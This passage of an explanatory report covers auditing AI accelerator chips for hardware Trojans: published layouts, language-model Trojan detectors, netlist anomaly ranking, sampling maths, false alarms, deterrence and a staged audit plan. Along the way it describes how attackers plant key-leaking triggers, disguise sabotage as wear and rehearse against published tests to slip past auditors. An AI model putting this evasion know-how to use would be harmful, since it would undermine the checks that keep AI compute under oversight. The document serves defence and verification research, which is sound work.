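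Scher and Thiergart also say that tracking depends on a secure supply chain that builds the right mechanisms into each chip. They are hopeful about verification in general because physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. That argument is convincing for counting chips in a data centre but less so for checking an untrusted design, because an inspector can't see what a circuit does by visiting the office where it was designed. For a design, the equivalent of physical access would be access to the design files.

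### Buterin's case for publishing layouts

In a post dated 26 November 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that companies should publish their chips' GDS files, which describe the shapes in every layer of the layout. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Warns Hardware Security Cannot Be Verified Without Open-Source Physical Chip Designs*, he doesn't think publishing a chip's source code in Verilog, a common language for describing circuits, is enough. Other engineers could use the code to build a chip that does the same thing, but not to inspect an existing chip, because the code doesn't specify where anything is on the chip.

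Buterin's main example is the implants in hardware wallets. A GDS file would not have exposed those, because the attackers added a separate board and left the security chip alone. He worries that future attackers will replace the chip with a lookalike that has hidden functions. He suggests infrared inspection with Huang's IRIS method as one way to look at the silicon. For subtler changes, he suggests more advanced imaging and sometimes taking the chip apart. He expects specialist auditors, journalists and civil groups to do much of this work, so ordinary buyers would not need microscopes. Buyers would still have to assume that their own chips were the same as the ones the specialists opened.

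Publishing a layout also makes it easier for counterfeiters to produce a convincing lookalike, but it gives little new help to an attacker at the foundry, who already has the file. Publication is therefore probably worthwhile for an auditor who suspects the designer or the foundry, though the benefit is less clear for one who mainly fears counterfeits.

Manufacturing is a bigger obstacle. To produce a layout, designers need the foundry's process design kit, which contains the rules and ready-made cells for a manufacturing process, and advanced foundries keep these kits secret. The open kits that Buterin lists are for old processes. GlobalFoundries has one for 180 nm, and SkyWater and the German institute IHP each have one for 130 nm. SkyWater calls its kit an experimental preview that is not yet intended for production. A 55 nm process from ICsprout is only partly open and is meant for research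 and prototypes.

Buterin considers roughly 25 nm a feasible long-term goal for open manufacturing. He accepts that such chips may not match the processors used for demanding AI work, and hopes the market will split into fast chips and chips that people can verify. CoinGape mentions wallets, connected devices and general computing as uses for verifiable chips.

An AI auditor could use a verifiable chip to monitor accelerators rather than to replace them. The small computers in Cankaya's design only have to direct data, calculate hashes and compare answers, and chips made with an older process might be fast enough for some of that. These chips are also easier to inspect with infrared light.

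### The cost in trade secrets

Nvidia would give up valuable information if it disclosed the full design of a leading accelerator. A competitor with the source code and layout could learn how Nvidia arranged its arithmetic circuits, moved data between them and saved power. The company might not be free to disclose everything, because the layout contains cells that belong to the foundry and may contain blocks licensed from other vendors. US controls on exporting chip technology could also restrict disclosure if the auditor worked for the Chinese government.

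The designer could instead let auditors examine the files in a guarded room and leave with only a verdict. This limits copying but has the same problem as information barriers in nuclear inspections. The auditors must trust the computer that displays the files, and the designer must trust that the auditors' software doesn't record them. The auditors would also need a way to connect the files to the delivered chips, such as a published hash of the layout and permission to bring images of opened chips into the room.

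A government buying large numbers of accelerators might be able to insist on such a review, especially under a treaty, but an ordinary customer could not. Disclosure is more realistic for security modules and small monitoring chips, because their designs contain fewer secrets and are quicker to review. An auditor who sees only those designs cannot rule out tampering in the arithmetic circuits by inspection and must check the circuits' outputs instead.

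### Language models that read chip designs

An accelerator's disclosed design would be far too large to read by hand, but much of it would be repeated. If all the roughly 20 billion gates that would fit on an H100 belonged to its 144 identical multiprocessors, each would have about 140 million. An auditor would need to check one multiprocessor, confirm that the others were exact copies, and then examine any circuits that appear only once. Researchers have built several tools that could help.

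PEARL, from the University of Missouri, uses language models to judge whether a piece of Verilog contains a Trojan and to explain the answer. The researchers gave the models zero, one or a few examples and did not train them specially for the task. According to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo was up to 97% accurate and DeepSeek-V2 about 91%. Both models are old, so current ones would probably do better.

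The test circuits came from Trust-Hub, the shared library of Trojans, and from ISCAS 85 and 89, two sets of standard circuits from the 1980s. These are public, so the language models may have seen some of them, or descriptions of them, during training, but a designer hiding a backdoor would use a new one. Even if PEARL wrongly flagged only 3% of clean blocks, engineers would have 30 clean blocks to investigate in a design with 1,000. Because PEARL reads source code, it can't find anything that a foundry adds later.

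VeriChat, from the University of Florida, combines a language model with standard design software. Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *VeriChat*, tested it on the encryption block with the three-byte trigger and the flickering light. The system worked in four stages:

1. It checked the code for syntax errors and found none.
2. It converted the code to gates and found seven flip-flops that a plain version of the block would not need.
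3. It wrote a simulation that fed the block the exact trigger, and the key leaked through the light over eight cycles.
4. It wrote a rule that the light must stay off after the trigger, and a formal checker found a violation.

The three trigger bytes were in the code, so the system did not have to guess among 16.8 million possibilities. The search is much easier when the designer discloses the design. The second stage worked because AES is a public standard, so the system could tell which flip-flops were unnecessary.

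The test was easier than a real audit would be. The researchers planted the Trojan themselves, as Help Net Security points out, and one of the seven extra flip-flops was named "trojan_armed", a revealing name that a malicious designer would avoid. The researchers describe only this one Trojan and no trial on a clean block, so there is no detection rate or false-alarm rate. VeriChat's score of 87.73% is the share of factual claims in its answers to 40 questions that were correct, and does not measure how well it finds Trojans.

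The formal result is also weaker than Saha and colleagues suggest when they say it mathematically proves the leak. The checker reported the violation at step 1, but the trigger takes three steps to arrive. The checker probably started with the Trojan already active, because formal checkers can start from any combination of stored values unless the user rules some out. The simulation is better evidence that the trigger works. The formal check also covered only a limited number of steps, so the same method could miss a Trojan triggered by a long counter.

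### Ranking gates by how unusual their connections are

Popryho and colleagues look for odd connections using only the netlist, without a language model or a specification. They assume that an outside vendor or design house may have planted a Trojan in the netlist. Their software first converts the circuit to an and-inverter graph, in which every gate is a two-input AND and each connection either inverts its signal or passes it unchanged. An OR gate, for example, becomes an AND gate with both inputs and the output inverted. The conversion removes differences in style and makes repeated structures look the same.

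The program then learns a list of numbers for each gate, so that it can predict which gates connect to which. It scores a connection from gate u to gate v as

s = uᵀ R v

where u and v stand for the two gates' lists of numbers and R is a table for the type of connection. There are four basic types, because a connection can go to the first or second input and can be inverted or not. Connections that resemble many others in the circuit get high scores. A Trojan's trigger often joins signals that have little to do with each other, so its connections should get low scores. The program ranks the gates, and an engineer examines the most suspicious ones.

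The researchers used public Trojans from Trust-Hub and larger public designs with injected Trojans. The largest design combines a small processor with encryption circuits and has 9.87 million nodes. On average, a random Trojan gate ranked above a random clean gate 84% of the time, although the paper's conclusion gives 81%. An engineer who examined the top 10% of each list would have seen 60% of the Trojan gates.

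| Designs | Nodes | Trojan gates in the top 5% | Trojan gates in the top 10% | Trojan gates in the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Trust-Hub circuits | 609 to 8,389 | 4% to 98% | 10% to 100% | 31% to 100% |
| Six larger designs | 14,013 to 9.87 million | 10% to 42% | 90% | 94% to 97% |

The results for the larger designs need checking. The method ranked exactly 90% of the Trojan gates in the top 10% of its list on all six designs, and a simpler method used for comparison ranked exactly 75% there on all six, which is surprisingly regular. Some of the figures for Ibex, the open-source processor core, also conflict. The top 5% of the list contained 10% of the Trojan gates, the next 5% contained another 80%, and the next 10% contained another 5%. A random Trojan gate must therefore outrank a random clean one at least 0.10 × 95% + 0.80 × 90% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 85.5%, of the time. The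 paper reports 83%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong unless they come from different rankings.

Even if the results are right, an engineer would have many nodes to check. The top 5% of the largest design contains about 490,000 nodes, of which about 72 belong to the Trojan, though finding one of those might be enough to expose it. The Trust-Hub circuits also have no scan chains or other test circuits, which have unusual connections for legitimate reasons. Popryho and colleagues suggest removing such circuits before the analysis, but an untrusted designer could then hide the Trojan among them.

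The ranking can't show that a design is free of Trojans, because even a clean circuit's list has a top 10%. The method also doesn't cover layout changes or analog Trojans such as A2, so it would complement imaging rather than replace it. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the design, so a multiprocessor with 140 million gates, which would be at least 14 times as large as the biggest design tested, seems manageable.

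### A missing check in an open accelerator

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) is a survey with a case study on NVDLA, a small AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. In the case study, an automated system examined the module that receives configuration requests and forwards them to other parts of the chip. A language model listed what needed protecting, described a possible attack and wrote the tests.

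The system sent 31 simulated requests without any proof of permission, and the module accepted them all. The system detected 30 of them arriving at other parts of the accelerator and flagged them as violations, while the other went to an unused address. The requests have no field that identifies the sender, so the module cannot reject unauthorised ones. This could matter because some of the destinations control access to the memory that holds the model's weights.

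Nobody planted a Trojan in this test, so the result doesn't measure how well the system would find a hidden circuit. Hasan and colleagues also don't claim that NVDLA is insecure in use. Another part of the chip may block unauthorised requests before they reach the module.

A malicious designer could leave out a permission check, which is easier than adding a Trojan. The chip would have no trigger, extra gates or unusual power consumption, and its silicon would match its layout. The ranking method would have no added connections to flag. If an auditor found the gap, the designer could call it a mistake, and the auditor would struggle to prove otherwise. To find the gap, the auditor needs a rule specifying who may send which requests, and for a proprietary accelerator, the designer may be the only one who has written such a rule.

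## What samples and alarms can prove

An auditor with a working test and a trustworthy reference must still decide how many chips to examine and what to conclude when one fails. The number to examine depends mostly on how many chips the attacker altered. The conclusion depends on how often untampered chips fail the same test and whether anyone can tell sabotage from a fault.

### How many chips to examine

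Suppose that an attacker has altered a share f of a large fleet, and the auditor picks n chips at random. Each pick misses the tampered chips with probability 1 − f, so all n picks miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance of including at least one tampered chip, this must fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

The auditor needs to sample 299 chips if the attacker altered 1% of the fleet, and 2,995 if the attacker altered 0.1%. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it.

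Picking a tampered chip helps only if the test detects it. For a test with detection rate d, the auditor replaces f with d × f, so if the test catches half of tampered chips, the auditor needs to test 598 chips instead of 299. This calculation assumes that the test misses chips by chance, as when a speck of dust hides an altered cell in one image but not in the next. If the test misses a Trojan because none of the test inputs activates its trigger, it will miss that Trojan in every chip that has it.

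If 299 chips pass a perfect test, the auditor can be 95% confident that the attacker altered less than 1% of the fleet. In a fleet of 100,000, almost 1,000 chips could still be tampered with. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) also warns inspectors of plant shipments that sampling can never prove that a pest is absent, only that it is rarer than some level. According to a 1982 safeguards manual from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sampling error in pass-or-fail inspections disappears only when the inspector examines every item.

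For a known number of tampered chips, m, in a fleet of N, a slightly different formula allows for the fact that the auditor never picks the same chip twice:

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann use a formula of this kind for nuclear inspections in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*. If ten chips in a fleet of 100,000 are tampered with, the auditor must examine about 25,900 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance. If only one chip is tampered with, the auditor must examine 95,000 to have the same 95% chance of including it. Opening 25,900 accelerators at $30,000 each would destroy almost $780 million of hardware, and fully imaging even one could take years.

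If the foundry's masks are altered, every chip is affected, so the auditor needs to sample only one. The foundry could make detection harder by using altered masks for only one production lot. A lot is often 25 wafers, each holding about 60 dies the size of an H100's, which makes about 1,500 chips. The auditor would then need a random sample of about 200. If the lot numbers were reliable, the auditor could instead take one chip from each of the fleet's 67 or so lots and be certain of including an altered one, but those numbers come from the foundry, which may be the suspect.

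### Why the selection must be random

These formulas assume that every chip is equally likely to be in the sample. A supplier that knows which chips the auditor will examine can make sure those are clean, so the auditor learns nothing about the rest. In the alleged Supermicro smuggling scheme, the inspectors examined replicas that the suspects had set out for them.

The auditor should therefore wait until the chips have arrived, list every serial number, including those of spares, and only then draw the sample. If the auditor and the data centre's operator distrust each other, each can choose a secret number and publish its hash. They then reveal the numbers and use the sum to select the chips. Because of the hashes, neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so neither can steer the result. The auditor must also watch the selected chips until the test, so that nobody can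 swap them.

The choice of tests should be unpredictable too. *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) models a manufacturer that inserts one of four types of Trojan and a buyer that can test for only two. The Trojans do 1, 2, 4 or 12 units of damage, and the manufacturer pays a fine of 8 if caught. If the buyer always tested for the two most harmful types, the manufacturer would insert one of the others. At the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, both choose at random. By the paper's equations, the buyer tests for the most harmful type about 71% of the time and the least harmful about 35%.

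The damage figures are invented, and in the model a test for the right type always succeeds, which is far from true of real tests. The advice to vary the tests doesn't depend on either assumption. Learning from an attacker's past behaviour is riskier. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024) describes a version of the game in which the defender first studies the attacker's strategy, and notes that the attacker can "play dumb" during that stage.

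### Why most alarms are false

Testing every chip avoids the sampling problem but produces many false alarms. Suppose ten chips in a fleet of 100,000 have been tampered with, and a side-channel test has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. The test would flag nine of the ten tampered chips and about 1,000 of the 99,990 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged chips would be tampered with.

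In general, the share of flagged chips that are tampered with is

d × f / (d × f + a × (1 − f))

where a is the false-alarm rate. When tampering is rare, this share depends heavily on a. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add one tampered chip to the list, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 900 clean ones.

The total number of alarms is also uninformative. A clean fleet would produce about 1,000 alarms, and that number would typically vary by about 30 through chance, so nine extra alarms would not stand out.

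A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged chips, helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's:

| Tests failed | Tampered chips | Clean chips | Share tampered with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Three | 7.3 | 0.1 | 99% |

Each extra test also clears some tampered chips by mistake. The auditor can accept this when looking for evidence that someone attacked the fleet, because one confirmed Trojan is enough. These mistakes matter more when the aim is to remove every tampered chip.

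A clean but leaky chip will fail the same measurement again the next day, so repeating the measurement is not an independent test. If half of the 1,000 clean chips failed the second test for the same reason as the first, about 500 would remain on the list instead of ten. The second test should therefore have different sources of error. An infrared image, for example, doesn't depend on leakage current, although it would reveal only a fairly large change.

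### Telling sabotage from a defect

Further tests can rule out a measurement error, but a chip that is really abnormal may have an ordinary defect rather than a Trojan. The fleet in the example would contain ten chips with Trojans and about 100 with ordinary defects that silently corrupt data, so a functional test that caught both kinds would find about ten defective chips for every Trojan.

An attacker can also make sabotage look like a defect. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* distinguishes Trojans that add or remove components from "parametric" ones, which make a chip less reliable. An attacker can thin the chip's wires, weaken its transistors or expose it to radiation. The chip then makes errors or fails whenever the affected part is heavily used, as a chip that is marginal by accident does.

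*Exploiting Semiconductor Properties for Hardware Trojans* (2009) proposes sabotage that looks like ageing. Small changes to the manufacturing process make selected transistors wear out early, although they work normally when new. According to *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022), an attacker could do this by changing the doping, the thickness of a transistor's insulating oxide layer, or the voltage at which it switches on. The attack is plausible, but the 2009 paper did not demonstrate it and left simulations for later. The paper also claims that the altered transistors would show no discrepancy in any test after production. This is probably too strong, because manufacturers can speed up ageing by running chips hot and at high voltage, which could expose the early wear.

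The auditor can narrow down the cause of a failure in several ways:

- **Change the conditions.** Errors that come and go with temperature and voltage suggest a marginal defect, whereas a digital trigger that depends on the data should fire every time the same data arrives.
- **Try the same input on other chips.** If they all give the same wrong answer, a random defect is very unlikely. The cause could be a Trojan in the design or masks, but it could also be an honest design error, like the one that made Intel's Pentium processor get some divisions wrong in 1994.
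- **Image the faulty region.** Wear and dust can't produce a working gate that is absent from the layout, but a thin wire may be an accident.
- **Compare failure rates.** If 50 of every 1,000 chips sold to one customer fail within a year, and only five of every 1,000 sold elsewhere, chance is not the explanation. A bad batch still could be.

An attacker who wants to be able to deny responsibility will therefore prefer to weaken existing parts rather than add new ones. This gives the attacker much less control. A transistor that wears out early can slow a rival's training runs, but the attacker can't choose exactly when it fails or use it to leak an encryption key.

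Proof of sabotage also doesn't identify the saboteur. If the Trojan is in the design files, the suspects are the designer and any vendor of licensed blocks. If it is only in the silicon, the suspects are the foundry and the mask maker. In either case, an employee may have acted without the company's knowledge.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous findings under an AI treaty. The inspector first asks for an explanation, then investigates the suspicious site more closely, for example by sampling more of its chips. If doubts remain, the two sides can allow more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases the inspector can demand that the data centre shut down during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties, so that a state can't get away with a serious violation by dividing it into several ambiguous ones. But partial penalties would also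 punish innocent states for defective chips, so they would work only if both sides had agreed beforehand on how many failures to expect.

### Whether the risk of exposure deters attackers

An auditor doesn't have to find every Trojan if the fear of exposure stops people from planting them. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) develops this argument for cryptographic protocols that let several parties calculate something together without revealing their data. Most earlier protocols were designed either for parties who follow the rules but may be curious about each other's data, or for parties who will do anything to cheat. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but weighs the gain against the risk of being caught. They think this describes many companies, politicians and diplomats.

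A protocol has a deterrence factor ε if it catches an attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. One such protocol resembles opening a sample of chips. One party prepares several encrypted versions of a calculation. The other party opens and checks all but one, chosen at random, and then uses the unopened one. If one of ten versions is rigged, it escapes detection only if it is the one left unopened, so the cheat has about a 90% chance of being caught.

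For chips, suppose that an attacker gains G if a Trojan escapes detection and loses L if investigators prove who planted it. They can prove this with probability p once they have found the Trojan. The attack is not worthwhile if (1 − ε) × G is less than ε × p × L, which means that

ε > G / (G + p × L)

The table applies this to ten tampered chips in a fleet of 100,000, with a test that never misses.

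| Loss compared with gain | Chance of proving who did it | Chance of detection needed | Chips to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times as large | 100% | 10% | 1,050 |
| 9 times as large | 25% | 31% | 3,600 |
| One tenth as large | 100% | 91% | 21,300 |
| Any size | 0% | 100% | 99,991 |

In the most favourable case, examining about 1,050 chips is enough to deter the attacker, while a 95% chance of finding a tampered chip requires examining 25,900. The argument therefore appeals to people who design treaty inspections, including Cankaya, whose system checks only a random sample of the work. But an attacker who can always deny responsibility loses nothing by trying, so the auditor would have to examine almost the whole fleet.

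Saad and colleagues' game gives a similar result. With their damage figures, the manufacturer gains by planting Trojans if the fine is less than about 3.1. With the fine of 8, it would still gain if the buyer could prove guilt and collect the fine less than about 39% of the time.

Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol almost never accuse an honest party, because otherwise a real cheat could deny the charge by blaming a "protocol anomaly". All the honest parties must also agree on who cheated, or they can't punish anyone. A side-channel test with a 1% false-alarm rate falls far short of the first standard, and finding a Trojan that any of several companies could have inserted may not meet the second.

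They also consider a cheat who stops halfway and claims the computer crashed. They answer that an honest party can save its data and messages to disk and resume after a crash, so a permanent failure at the critical moment would look suspicious. An auditor can use part of this idea by recording the inputs that led to each failure and keeping the failed chip. But a record can't show whether a transistor wore out early by accident.

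Other attackers have little to fear from exposure. If an intelligence agency bribes a foundry worker, the foundry suffers most of the reputational damage. The criminals behind the Ledger implants had no public reputation to protect. A government preparing for war, as in the third row of the table, might care far more about disabling a rival's data centres than about avoiding a scandal.

An attacker who needs to succeed only once can keep trying if each failure looks like a defect. Even if the auditor catches 90% of attempts, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can improve those odds by buying the same chips and rehearsing against the auditor's published tests.

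The timing of the check also matters. In the strongest version of their definition, Aumann and Lindell require that a cheat who is caught learn nothing, because a cheat who may keep the gains has less reason to stop. An auditor who finds a Trojan before the chip is installed denies the attacker any gain, but a Trojan found a year later may already have leaked a model.

Deterrence is therefore most convincing against a large chipmaker or foundry that could lose its customers, and for tampering that leaves clear physical evidence, such as added gates. It is weak against anonymous attackers and sabotage that looks like ordinary wear.

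### A staged audit

Nuclear inspectors already combine cheap tests on many items with expensive tests on a few. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan* describes three types of measurement and how to combine several methods in one plan. Lu and colleagues calculate how many items to measure at each level, with smaller samples for the more sensitive instruments.

An auditor of AI chips could do something similar. The SL5 Standard asks developers to test a sample of accelerators but doesn't say how many, so they could use the formulas above to choose. For a fleet of 100,000, a reasonable plan would be:

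| Stage | Chips | Tampering it addresses | Tampering it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation and supply records | All | Replicas, altered firmware, duplicate identities | Changed circuits, components added to the board |
| Functional tests, including speed and memory | All | Relabelled parts, Trojans that fire and change a checked answer | Dormant Trojans, Trojans that only leak data |
| Side-channel tests and board inspection | About 3,300 | Added components, substituted dies, very large Trojans | Trojans of a few thousand gates |
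| Imaging of selected blocks | About 70, plus unexplained failures | Changes to the masks in those blocks | Changes elsewhere or in only a few chips, lookalike cells, Trojans in the layout itself |

Testing the 3,300 chips in the third stage gives a 95% chance of detecting at least one tampered chip if the attacker altered 0.1% of the fleet and the test has a 90% detection rate. With a 1% false-alarm rate, about 33 clean chips would also fail. An independent second test would clear nearly all of those but reduce the chance of detecting a tampered chip to about 93%. These error rates are assumptions, since nobody has published any for Trojans in a data-centre accelerator. A larger sample won't help if the test can't detect a particular Trojan at all.

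For the imaging stage, the auditor could take one chip from each production lot and image a single important block, such as the security module. At the speeds estimated earlier, ten microscopes would need five or six months to photograph one layer of a one-square-millimetre block on 67 chips. The auditor should choose these chips at random, because chips made from masks containing a small Trojan would probably pass all the earlier tests. The auditor should also send chips with unexplained test failures to the laboratory.

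Checking chips differs from nuclear inspections in one important respect. The IAEA aims to find at least one defective item if enough material is missing for a "significant quantity", as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. A thief who needs that much material can take a lot from a few items, which a crude test on a large sample should reveal. If the thief instead takes a little from many items, a sensitive test on a small sample should find one of them.

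A chip attacker could sometimes escape both the crude tests and the small sample, because a Trojan that leaks an encryption key can be tiny and need be in only one chip. Masks are expensive, so a foundry that alters a circuit usually does so on at least a whole wafer, which makes a single tampered chip less likely. But if 60 chips in a fleet of 100,000 were tampered with, a random sample of 70 would still have only about a 4% chance of including even one of them.

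Some Trojans and some kinds of early wear show up only after installation, if at all. The auditor should therefore continue to recompute a random sample of the chips' real work on other hardware, and keep any chip that gives a wrong answer instead of returning it to the manufacturer.
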